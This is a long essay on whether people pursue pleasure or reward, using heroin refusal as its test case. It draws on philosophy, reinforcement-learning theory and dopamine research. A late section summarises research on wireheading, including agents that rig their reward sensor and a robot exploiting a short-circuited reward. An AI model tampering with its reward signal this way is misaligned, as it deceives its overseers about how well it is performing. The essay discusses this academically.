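Carruthers's current position, set out in *Human Motives*, combines hedonism about how people choose with pluralism about what they choose things for. According to its library summary, the book supports a form of motivational hedonism while making room for genuine altruism and for duty as a motive in its own right. According to another description, these views are compatible if pleasure represents its object as good, because pleasure can then move people towards many different ends, including another person's welfare. If pleasure were instead an intrinsically good property of experience, hedonism in the usual sense would follow.

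Carruthers (2025) keeps to this view in *Pleasure and Desire*. He explains desire through pleasure, as a representation of an action or outcome with some pleasure built into it. He argues that philosophers have this relation backwards when they define a pleasure as an experience one wants to have or continue, since people enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting to go on finishing it. On his account, a desire can be incorrect, as a belief can, if its object lacks the adaptive value it seems to have. The desire for a drug that produced enormous pleasure but no adaptive benefit would presumably be an extreme case.

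One of his phrases is still open to a hedonist reading. He writes that the pleasure people feel when they imagine an outcome in effect turns the image into a representation of a future pleasant event. "Pleasant" could mean that they find the event attractive now, or that they expect to enjoy it when it comes. Most of the dispute about hedonism is over whether those are the same.

### Worley's constructive account

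Worley accepts most of this evidence, but in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* he rejects the claim that valence represents value. He thinks this claim explains something simple, a feedback signal, in terms of something more complicated. This objection seems weaker if the value is adaptive value, which existed long before anyone valued anything. On his own "constructive" account, the brain builds value out of valence. He describes the brain as a loose hierarchy of control systems, each like a thermostat, that use valence to signal whether things are moving towards their set points. In his view, what people call their values is the experience of adding up those signals.

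His formal model has few parts. Let x be a possible state of the world, and H(x) that state as person H perceives it. Each control system i has a valence function vᵢ, which assigns a number to H(x), and an aggregation function A combines the numbers into one:

P(x) = A(v₁(H(x)), v₂(H(x)), …, vₙ(H(x)))

The person likes x at least as much as y exactly when P(x) ≥ P(y). Worley does not specify A, but the simplest choice is addition. Because the model ranks states by comparing single numbers, the ranking is always complete and has no loops. He is not sure this is an advantage, since no brain could compute a ranking of every possible world. He also notes that the model describes a person's values only at one moment.

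A more serious difficulty for our purposes is that Worley defines the valence functions for a person who is *in* a perceived state, whereas someone making a choice is not yet in any of the states on offer. Suppose three systems respond to an evening of pizza with friends and to clean super-heroin, and A simply adds the results:

| | Bodily pleasure | Company | Self-control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
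| Imagining pizza with friends | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Imagining super-heroin | 4 | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Eating pizza with friends | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Being on super-heroin | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the model uses the valence of imagining each option, it ranks pizza first and predicts that the person will refuse the drug. If it uses the valence of being there, it ranks the drug first, which implies that a person who refuses is acting against their own preferences. The formula is the same in both cases. In these terms, the commenter's point about heroin is that people choose by something like the valence of imagining each option (the first two rows), and needn't be trying to reach the state with the highest valence once they are in it (the last two).

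### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed a much more general link between goals and reward in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If this is true of people, it might seem to follow that they pursue reward.

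In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and gambles between them. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must not be circular. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it must also prefer a coin-flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin-flip between a banana and chocolate. If it ranks one prospect between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle one.

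The fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same experience t in front of two possible futures must scale the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount factor γ give every history a value u that obeys

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where h is the rest of the history and r depends only on the latest experience.

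Ordinary preferences break the fifth condition. Suppose someone who is eating out two nights running wants variety, and so prefers pizza then curry to pizza twice, and curry then pizza to curry twice. Write p for pizza and c for curry. The first preference requires r(p) + γ(p)r(c) to be greater than r(p) + γ(p)r(p), so r(c) must be greater than r(p). The second requires r(p) to be greater than r(c), so no rewards for the two meals can fit both preferences. This can be fixed by letting the reward for a meal depend on what the person ate the night before. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are enough if reward can depend on the whole history.

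Other researchers reject the hypothesis. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward that doesn't depend on history cannot express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what remains possible, such as never losing the ability to return home. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that putting goals into a reward function rules out values that can't be compared, as some philosophers think justice and mercy can't. A 2025 follow-up, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, applies the criticism to living things. A fixed formula can merge several drives, such as hunger and thirst, into one number, so having several is not in itself a problem. A problem arises when a drive sets a minimum to be met instead of a quantity to increase.

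This debate is about whether some reward function could describe a set of goals, not whether people pursue a signal in the brain. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a fixed way of behaving, because a theorist can assign a reward of +1 to whatever the agent does and −1 to everything else. By that method, a person who refuses heroin maximises reward, because the theorist assigned +1 to refusing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, accordingly treat reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering of behaviours.

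So even if the reward hypothesis were entirely correct, the heroin question would remain open. Sutton does not equate reward with pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports on a 2023 conference session in which Sutton and Haas applied the hypothesis to human morality and motivation. In one example, an athlete who trains through pain finds the reward in reaching a goal. The two disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

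### Pleasant ideas and ideas of pleasure

Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself. This is one of the better everyday arguments for hedonism, although he opposes the general view. He points out that if people only steered towards futures in which they had eaten pizza, they would choose the pizza.

The guess is plausible, but pizza is a favourable example because people eat it largely for enjoyment. Suppose instead that a friend is seriously ill, and you can choose either that the friend recovers but you feel no joy about it, or that you feel the joy but the friend does not recover. Few people would admit to wanting the second. The two cases suggest that pleasure is one of the things people want, and that how much it matters varies a good deal from one choice to another.

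Joseph Butler gave the classic argument against hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. Appetites, he wrote, are "towards external things themselves". Eating gives people pleasure and swallowing a stone does not, because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on the appetite, so the appetite must come first, and it aims at food. Berg's view of valence in *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (2026) has a similar structure. He identifies good and bad feeling with the brain's measure of whether things are going better or worse than expected relative to a goal, and that measure requires a goal to exist first.

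Butler's argument does not refute hedonism. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out in 1992 that even if the pleasure of a meal comes from satisfying a desire for food, the person may have wanted food only because they expected the pleasure. Drugs are also a problem for Butler, because they can give intense pleasure to someone who had no previous desire for them. A hedonist can say that people are born enjoying certain things, learn which ones, and then pursue them for the enjoyment.

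Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of philosophers, made a distinction that holds up better. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he accepted that people always choose whichever idea is most pleasant, or least unpleasant, at the moment of decision. Carruthers later found evidence for a similar mechanism. But Schlick denied that people therefore always aim at their own pleasure, because a pleasant idea is not the same as the idea of pleasure. For example, the thought of a friend's recovery is pleasant, but it is about the friend rather than one's own pleasure.

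His distinction separates two rules for choosing:

- **Pleasant thought:** choose the option a for which v(thought of a) is highest now.
- **Most pleasure:** choose the option a for which the expected value of v₁ + γv₂ + γ²v₃ + … is highest, where v₁, v₂ and so on are the valences that will follow.

Suppose a woman with a week to live can leave her savings to her niece or spend them on a luxurious last week. The thought of her niece at university has a valence of 6 and the thought of the luxury a valence of 2, so she follows the first rule and leaves her niece the money. Her satisfaction at doing so has a valence of 3 a day, or 21 over the week, while the luxury would have brought 5 a day, or 35 in total (with γ = 1). Valence alone determined her choice, but she isn't a reward maximiser by the strict definition, because she gave up 14 units of valence and might have done the same had she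 known these figures.

*An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (Sennesh and Ramstead, 2025) suggests that valence first evolved to guide movement, and takes the roundworm *C. elegans* as its model. Certain nerve cells in the worm respond to relative changes in the concentration of an attractive chemical as the worm moves, and the worm steers towards the increase. It learns little or nothing about which cues come before which, so its movements depend on the present stimulus. Such a worm follows the signal without working towards the largest total. It could reach the highest concentration in a small patch and never get to a richer patch across a barren stretch.

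### Forecasts that learn from experience

The hedonist's best reply starts from the fact that people, like other vertebrates but unlike worms, learn to predict what will follow. The pleasantness of a thought is therefore partly a prediction, and each experience corrects it, as each piece of cheese corrected the mouse's. So the two rules will mostly pick the same option for anything people do often. A chess program chooses moves by a score it computes for each position, and we still describe it as trying to win. By the same standard, the hedonist can say that people are trying to get pleasure and use the pleasantness of their thoughts as a guide to it.

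According to this reply, the dying woman and the person who refuses heroin are both relying on forecasts that experience has had no chance to correct. If so, the two rules should lead to different choices mainly when people face a decision they make only once or have not made before, such as writing a will, having a first child or taking a first dose. Hedonism's critics tend to use such cases.

But the gap between forecast and experience can also close because the experience moves towards the forecast. Carruthers reports that beliefs about whether something is good change how good it feels, as with the wine. Someone who believes that a drug is degrading may enjoy it less for that reason. In that case, the person's existing values help determine what pleases them.

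The reply also has trouble explaining the choices of people who know what they are giving up. Suppose a doctor tells the dying woman that she will forget the bequest as soon as she has signed it, and so will get no satisfaction from it. If pleasure was her aim, she should now spend the money on herself. Many people would presumably still sign. (The experience machine, which offers a lifetime of simulated happiness, raises the same problem.) A hedonist may answer that she couldn't bear the thought of neglecting her niece. That may well be true, but the hedonist is then explaining her choice by how a thought feels now, and has given up the claim that she is after the most pleasure later.

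Hedonists can still argue that she never fully took in what the doctor told her. They can say the same of Byrnes, who is confident that cocaine would feel intense but is mostly unmoved by the idea. On their account, he believes it in words, but the belief has not reached the system that produces valence. To test this, researchers would have to measure how attractive an option feels before and after people become convinced, without trying it, that it would bring them great pleasure. If the attraction always rose to match the new belief, the two rules would agree even about an untried drug, and hedonism would be close to correct. If the attraction often did not change, valence could cause every choice people make without being what they are trying to get.

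## The view that reward is evidence about what is worth wanting

When someone looks at a tree, light from the tree produces a signal in their retina, and the brain uses that signal to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, and people don't try to get more of the signal. De Font-Reaulx thinks reward works much the same way. The taste of cheese triggers a reward signal, and the mind uses that signal to estimate how much the cheese is worth. On this view, which he calls evidentialism, people could learn everything they value from reward signals without having any reason to seek those signals.

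Some philosophers already compare desire with perception. McCormack (2023) uses the name perceptualism for the view that desiring something means having it appear good to you in some respect, much as a tree appears near. De Font-Reaulx instead holds that the signals that change people's desires play the role of perception.

He presented evidentialism in May 2026 as his answer to the puzzle of reward, which is to find one thing that can be both teacher and target. He first rejected two other answers.

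### Innate signals or acquired goals

The simplest answer, nativism, is that reward consists of the signals that food, sex and injury trigger innately. These signals would be well suited to guiding learning, because they are simple and stable, and the temporal-difference rule requires something like them. De Font-Reaulx objects that they would be poor goals. If people aimed at them, love and science would become mere means to reward, which is a familiar complaint, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button for reward. But people regard even compulsive doomscrolling as pathological, and they can resist it when they reflect.

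Both objections assume that the nativist thinks innate signals both train people and are what people aim at. Turner can accept the first claim and deny the second. So the objections are a good reason to distinguish what trains people from what they aim at, but evidentialism isn't the only way to do that.

Juechems and Summerfield (2019) argue in *Where does value come from?* that animals, unlike a program learning a video game, receive no points from their environment. They get only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and have to work out what those are worth. That worth seems to depend on more than innate responses, since a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian or to someone nervous before an exam.

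Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward is progress towards a goal, and they start from a model of hunger and thirst. The animal has a setpoint for each need, and the reward for an action is how much closer it brings the animal to its setpoints. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food, so that its distance from the setpoints is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire further setpoints as they learn, for things like financial stability and moral worth.

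There is good evidence that goals affect what people find rewarding. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, report that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had aimed for. People can also learn from an outcome that is new and meaningless to them, as long as it fits their current goal.

De Font-Reaulx has two objections to defining reward this way. One is that people have to learn goals such as proving a famous conjecture in mathematics, and if learning requires a target, they must have had a target before they had the goal. The other is that such a goal plays a very different role in the mind from a simple reinforcer like calories. Molinaro and Collins themselves concede that their theory "can become somewhat circular", because goals determine what is valuable and people choose goals by their value. (They think this circularity might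 help to explain habits and addiction.)

The regress would stop if the first goals were innate, like the setpoints for food and water. But we would still need to explain how a creature with those goals comes to aim at a mathematical proof for its own sake. Heroin is also awkward for this view, because it trains people even when it serves none of their goals. A defender could say that the drug imitates progress towards an innate setpoint. That seems plausible, but it treats the signal as information that can be false, which is close to evidentialism.

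### A hidden parameter

De Font-Reaulx holds that people learn from innate signals but aim at a different quantity, which he calls basic value. The signals are evidence about basic value. Basic value replaces r in the textbook definition of an ideal learner, so a value estimate is a prediction of future basic value.

Theorists usually describe a learner's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the reward for each step. De Font-Reaulx replaces the reward with a basic value uθ(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A parameter θ (unrelated to the θ in the policy-gradient formula) determines this value, and the learner never sees θ. After each step, the learner receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on θ and on that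 step.

A learner that reasons by Bayes' rule starts with a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis about θ and updates it after each observation:

new b(θ) = P(o | s, a, s′, θ) · b(θ) / P(o | s, a, s′)

The denominator is the overall probability that the learner gave to the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The learner's value estimate is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by these probabilities. With enough experience, the estimate settles on the correct value if the learner's model of the situation is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading.

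A simpler learner can do without probabilities and put o where the temporal-difference rule has r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[o + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This also converges, for a learner that stores its estimates in a table, if the signal is unbiased. That means that for every step the average signal must equal the basic value:

E[o | s, a, s′] = uθ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true value of the parameter. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1 and produces a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The individual signals are always wrong, but they average 1, and the learner's estimate settles there if the learning rate shrinks suitably. Now suppose a sugary drink has a basic value of −1 and produces an average signal of 3. The estimate settles at 3, and more drinks only make it more precise. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example of failure, in which basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds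 to sugar. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value exactly.

The simple learner would treat heroin like the drink, and after a few doses it would behave exactly like a learner that wanted the signal for its own sake. So separating basic value from the signal doesn't by itself protect it from heroin. The learner also has to recognise that some signals are misleading.

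De Font-Reaulx thinks reflection makes this possible. Someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no new reward signal from eating it. Similarly, a person can disregard an artificial reward once they know where it came from, as they can disregard an optical illusion. In comments on Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design*, De Font-Reaulx argues that a learner in this position might have no incentive to wirehead, since that would only add noise to its evidence. "Noise" understates the problem, because noise averages out over time, whereas a drug pushes every reading in the same direction.

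Byrnes was not persuaded. He saw the reward function as whatever occupies a particular place in a learning algorithm, and thought the details of the algorithm determine whether the trained agent cares about it. He doubted that people treat their innate drives either as what they want or as evidence of what they want. De Font-Reaulx knew of no well-known algorithm that quite fits his own description, but thought some existing Bayesian ones could be adapted.

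### Eating ant larvae

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell reached a similar view by considering how people talk. People often say that something they thought they wanted disappointed them when they got it, or that an ambition they pursued for years now seems to have been more of a social script. Such remarks suggest that people have beliefs about their own values, and that these beliefs can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people revise these beliefs using evidence, as they do their other beliefs, and that reward is the evidence.

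In the main example, a person tries escamoles for the first time. They taste good, so the person comes to believe that escamoles are good. Then someone explains that escamoles are ant larvae. The person imagines eating squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers their estimate of how good escamoles are. Someone else mentions that escamoles are very healthy, and the estimate rises again. This time it changes without a reward signal, because the person already believes that health is valuable and only has to draw the conclusion.

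Finally, the person thinks about the disgust. It could be a sign that they do not value eating escamoles, but they also know that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths, which would produce the same disgust even if they did value it. So they restore part of the value they had taken away, although they may still feel some disgust.

This last step is an example of "explaining away". When an effect has two independent possible causes, learning that one of them was present makes the other less probable. Lorell illustrates this with a pavement that could be wet from rain or from a randomly timed sprinkler. Someone who sees the wet pavement should think it probably rained, but should become less sure after learning that the sprinkler was on. The automatic aversion to insects corresponds to the sprinkler, and the person's actual values correspond to the rain.

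### Heroin by Bayes' rule

Heroin can be treated in the same way as the disgust. Suppose a person gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that some new experience is worth wanting. If it is, the probability of a strong reward signal is 0.9, and if it isn't, the probability is 0.1. The person has the experience and gets a strong signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is worth wanting is now

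(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

For a new food or a new friend, this would be a sensible conclusion. But suppose the experience is heroin, and the person knows that the drug acts directly on the brain and causes a strong signal whether or not it is worth wanting. Both probabilities of the signal are then 1, and the result is

(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3

The probability is the same as it was before the dose, so the person has learned nothing from the strongest reward of their life.

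People are often less certain than this about why something feels good. Let c be the probability that the experience triggers the signal directly, and suppose that otherwise the original 0.9 and 0.1 apply. If the person thinks c is the same whether or not the experience is worth wanting, one strong signal has these effects:

| c | Chance of signal if worth wanting | Chance of signal if not | Probability of being worth wanting |
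|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Even a one-in-two suspicion removes about three quarters of the increase.

The effect of repeated doses depends on c. If c is 0 and each signal is an independent reading, a second strong signal raises the probability from 0.79 to 0.97. If c is 0.5, ten strong signals in a row leave it at about 0.37, lower than after the first, because an experience that never fails to please is probably triggering the signal directly. In the model with work, friends and the drug, by contrast, every dose raised the drug's estimate.

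Explaining away removes a reason for thinking heroin good but doesn't show that it is bad, so someone whose estimate started at 0.8 would still be at 0.8. To account for why people refuse heroin, evidentialists also have to explain why people start with a low estimate, or why they have better evidence in favour of friends and work. De Font-Reaulx's comments under *Reward Function Design* suggest another reason for refusing. An agent that isn't sure its signals are accurate should be reluctant to do anything irreversible, because it may later discover that what it wanted was not valuable. A first dose of heroin, for example, could permanently change what a person wants.

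The more serious difficulty is that people who know how heroin works still become addicted to it. If everyone reasoned as in the calculation, accurate information about the drug would prevent addiction. De Font-Reaulx has a partial answer, because he describes reward signals as "pre-reflective" evidence. The system that stores value estimates could treat a signal as accurate even when the person knows it is misleading, just as the lines in some optical illusions still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. This fits the fact that some people crave a drug they consider worthless. But it also means that knowing the signal's source may not protect people once they have taken the drug, and that the simple learner's arithmetic may still describe a large part of the mind.

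### Which signals count as misleading

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent wireheading, as Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proved in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wentworth and Lorell, who suggest that people avoid wireheading by treating reward this way, note that Everitt and Hutter had already proposed an idealised version of their model. Everitt and Hutter's learner uses rewards to infer an unknown "true utility function", which gives the real worth of each state. When it receives a reward r in some state, it infers that the state is worth r. It therefore assigns maximum worth to a state in which it has rigged its own sensor to report the maximum reward. This learner makes the same choices as one that simply maximises reward.

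They solve the problem by allowing the learner to take an action only if, for every state that could result, the probability of receiving each reward equals the probability that the state is really worth that much. Consider a chess program that can receive 1, 0 or −1 and has no information about which positions are wins. It assigns a probability of 1/3 to any position being worth 1. But it can predict with certainty that a rigged sensor will report 1, so the two probabilities differ and the program may not rig the sensor.

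The heroin calculation contains the same kind of mismatch. Based only on beliefs about value, the person gave a strong signal a probability of 0.34, but anyone who knows what heroin does would give it a probability of nearly 1. The person could notice this mismatch before the first dose, so the restriction would explain why someone refuses a drug they have never tried. However, Everitt and Hutter build the restriction into a machine, and nobody has shown that brains contain anything like it.

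The brain can't learn from rewards alone which ones to distrust. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't know that the reward for cakes is the real one.

They prove a general result by pairing every possible world with its mirror image. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for both activities. In one world, cakes are truly worth 1 and showers 0. In the other, the true values are swapped and so is the sensor's error, so the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. However it divides ten steps between the activities, its true totals in the two worlds add up to 10, so it gets 5 or less in at least one of them. A robot that knew the truth would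 get 10 in either. In general, if any kind of corruption is possible, every learner's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

A person deciding between heroin and dinner with friends is in a similar position. To treat the heroin signal as the corrupt one, they need an assumption they cannot get from the signals, such as that chemicals acting directly on the brain tend to produce false rewards. This is reasonable for someone who has had years of ordinary rewards and has heard what drugs do. A person raised on super-heroin might find it much less obvious, since the drug would have produced most of the reward they had ever known.

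People also disagree about these assumptions. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a sequel to the post about escamoles, Wentworth and Lorell write that they would take a drug rush as a sign that something was interfering with their rewards. A commenter replies that some people say the drug is awesome and that they value it. The commenter attributes the difference to how each person feels about being someone who pursues the drug. On this account, people who dislike the idea, perhaps for social reasons, will describe the craving as an intrusion, while people who like it will describe the craving as what they want.

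Wentworth and Lorell hold that people give the drug's signal little weight because they recognise that it is unreliable. If the commenter is right, evidentialism may get the order of events backwards, because people first dislike the idea of wanting the drug and then call its signal unreliable. Both could happen, but the commenter's version is closer to Turner's view because it explains how people judge the signal by a desire they already have.

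### Discovering values or changing them

Evidentialism also requires something for the evidence to be about. A person who tries escamoles and likes them has learned how escamoles taste, but it is odd to say that they valued escamoles all along. People do say that they were wrong about what they wanted, but they also say that they used to care about something and no longer do, which suggests that the value itself changed.

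De Font-Reaulx holds that people's estimates of basic value change, but basic value itself never does. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he argues that rational agents treat an option's value like its weight, as a fact that doesn't depend on them. He denies that this commits him to real values in the world. He imagines a man, Kurt, who tries to achieve as much holiness as possible. Kurt's estimates of holiness can explain everything he does, even if holiness doesn't exist.

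This seems right about Kurt's behaviour, but it causes a problem for the convergence result, which requires a true parameter θ* for the estimates to approach. If there is no holiness, Kurt's estimates can't become more accurate, and no signal can mislead him about how much holiness something has. De Font-Reaulx treats the accuracy of value estimates as a further question. Until that question is answered, we can say that a person regards heroin's signal as misleading, but not that the signal is misleading.

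Wentworth and Lorell try to explain how a person's values can be real. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated creature, a "squirgle", that exists only on the screen. Viewers can still learn about the squirgle and be wrong about it, because the images are much easier to predict and summarise as pictures of one object. In their account, a person's values are real in the same sense, to the extent that a consistent set of values would compactly summarise the person's many reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and that human rewards might not fit it.

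This definition distinguishes a change in a person's values from a discovery about them. If ageing or pregnancy changes a person's rewards so much that two sets of values summarise the rewards better than one, the person's values have changed. But someone who thought they valued power may find that they are squeamish about stepping on others to get it, and realise that they would always have been. Their rewards fit the same values throughout, and only their beliefs about those values have changed.

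The definition's implications for heroin are less clear. Viewers assume a television is faulty if half the screen turns blue for a minute, but they would have much less reason to if it had been half blue since they first switched it on. Similarly, if a person took one dose after thirty years of ordinary life, the shortest summary of all their rewards would probably be ordinary values plus one interruption. For the person raised on super-heroin, the shortest summary might well be that they value super-heroin. In that case, the definition gives the same result as the heroin comment, in which people who grew up with the drug really want it.

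### A drug in the coffee

All three views can explain why someone refuses a drug they have never tried, so refusals alone can't distinguish between them. People's reactions to learning that a reward they have already enjoyed was artificial would be more informative.

Suppose a café secretly adds a tasteless drug to its coffee that raises the reward signal and has no other effects. A customer visits every day for a month and comes to love the place. Then the owner tells her about the drug. If she was coming for the good feeling, as a hedonist would expect, she should now want the drug. She might ask where to buy it, and she would have little reason to return to the café if she could get it more cheaply elsewhere.

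Turner and Byrnes would expect most of the credit for those rewards to have gone to the café, the coffee and the walk there. The confession doesn't directly undo that learning. The customer may stay away because she hates being deceived, but she should still feel somewhat drawn to the café, and that attraction should fade mainly as she drinks coffee there without the drug.

If evidentialism is correct, the café should lose much of its appeal as soon as she believes the confession, since she has lost her main evidence that it was special. She should not start wanting the drug, because she now knows it would have produced the same signal whatever the café was like. The clearest evidence for evidentialism would be if she wanted the café less before she had tried the coffee again, and did not come to want the drug.

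A mixed result would be harder to interpret. If the customer said the café was nothing special but still found herself walking there every morning, de Font-Reaulx could say her reflective estimate had changed before her pre-reflective one. Turner could reply that the part of her that chose the route had never been estimating anything.

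## Which brain signal the argument is about

The imaginary drug in the café's coffee only raised "the reward signal". Heroin raises dopamine, can cause euphoria, and relieves withdrawal in dependent users, and neuroscientists disagree about which of these effects trains people. The effects don't always occur together, so what the heroin example shows depends on which one we call the signal.

### From heroin to dopamine

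Opioid receptors are proteins on nerve cells that respond to opioids, including those the brain makes. The mu-opioid receptor matters most for heroin's appeal. Many mu-opioid receptors are on inhibitory cells in the ventral tegmental area, a small region deep in the brain. These cells normally limit the firing of nearby dopamine cells. Heroin makes the inhibitory cells less active, so the dopamine cells fire more and release more dopamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning and motivation.

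Corre, van Zessen and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to medial shell of the nucleus accumbens*, measured dopamine in mice using a sensor protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. After a first injection of heroin, dopamine began to rise within a minute and peaked after about three minutes. Cocaine produced a rise of similar size. Two drugs that act on other chemical messengers, serotonin and norepinephrine, produced no rise.

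The researchers then let mice press a lever for heroin. They had engineered some mice to carry a receptor that let an otherwise inactive drug silence their dopamine cells. In mice already taking heroin regularly, four days of silencing cut the average from 111 infusions to 15. Other mice had their dopamine cells silenced from the first session. They did not take up heroin until the silencing stopped, then quickly learned to press for it. The silencing drug had no effect on mice without the engineered receptor.

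These effects are large, but each group had only about five mice. They could mean that without dopamine, heroin no longer reinforced pressing, or that the mice lost the motivation to press for anything.

Corre and colleagues acknowledge older evidence that opioids can work without dopamine. Mice genetically unable to make dopamine still came to prefer a place where they had received morphine, and destroying the dopamine terminals in the nucleus accumbens did not stop animals from starting to take heroin. One proposal is that opioids first act through a different brain region, and that dopamine takes over only after the animal becomes dependent. The silencing results count against this because they show an effect from the first sessions. Dopamine is probably important to heroin's appeal from the start, but heroin may also act in other ways.

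### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, thought so too until experiments on rats' facial reactions changed their minds, as they recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024).

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. These reactions let researchers measure an animal's response to a taste without relying on its willingness to work for it. Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the lip-licking, which is evidence that dopamine does not produce pleasure. The researchers then used a nerve poison to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, a neighbouring region. These rats never ate, drank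 or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they reacted normally when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but did not make them seem to like it more.

Evidence from people is similar. Suppressing dopamine reduces how much people say they want a reward, including a drug, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

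Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a motivational pull that cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger. They put the word in quotation marks because this pull can occur without conscious desire and can persist in someone who sincerely wishes to quit. Liking seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids, according to *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*. If that is right, heroin can increase both "wanting" and liking, since it raises dopamine and acts on opioid receptors.

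In 1993 Robinson and Berridge used this distinction to explain addiction. In their incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to drugs and drug cues for months or years, but only in vulnerable people. Their "wanting" grows while their liking stays the same or declines. According to figures that Robinson and Berridge cite, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

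A rat's lip-licking shows how it reacts to sugar, not necessarily what it feels. The human ratings come closer to measuring felt pleasure, but none of these people had lost as much dopamine as the rats. Still, the two kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and it is unlikely that both are misleading.

The rats with almost no dopamine could still learn a new value for the sweet taste, which is also a problem for the idea that dopamine is the brain's only teaching signal. After the researchers trained them to associate the taste with something bad, the rats gaped at it instead of licking their lips.

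### Three thousand presses

If wanting and liking are separate, people might work for an opioid that they don't enjoy. Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) tested this in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* with five volunteers who had a history of injecting heroin. A volunteer had to press a lever 3,000 times to earn an injection into a muscle. A light flashed briefly after every 100 presses, then stayed on for 15 minutes when the volunteer had earned the injection. Volunteers could earn one injection each weekday, and each dose was available for a week. They also rated how much they liked the drug and tried to identify it.

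| Injection | Who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | The placebo did not sustain pressing | The baseline for comparison |
| 3.75 mg morphine | Four of the five | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 or 15 mg | All five | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five | Liking, and identification of the drug as "dope" |

So four people kept working for a morphine injection that they apparently could not tell from placebo. The light can't explain this, because it came with the placebo too. The morphine must have had some effect on them that the questionnaires didn't detect.

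With only five volunteers, the ratings could have missed slight pleasure or relief. The volunteers had also used heroin before, so their response to the low dose may have depended on years of earlier learning. We can't infer from them how someone would respond to a first dose or how much they would enjoy it.

A similar result with cocaine makes a simple measurement error less likely. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had tried each equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. A low dose may motivate users only fairly weakly, though. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster later found, in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, that raising the payment for an alternative made opioid users work less for the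 lowest effective dose of morphine but not for the highest.

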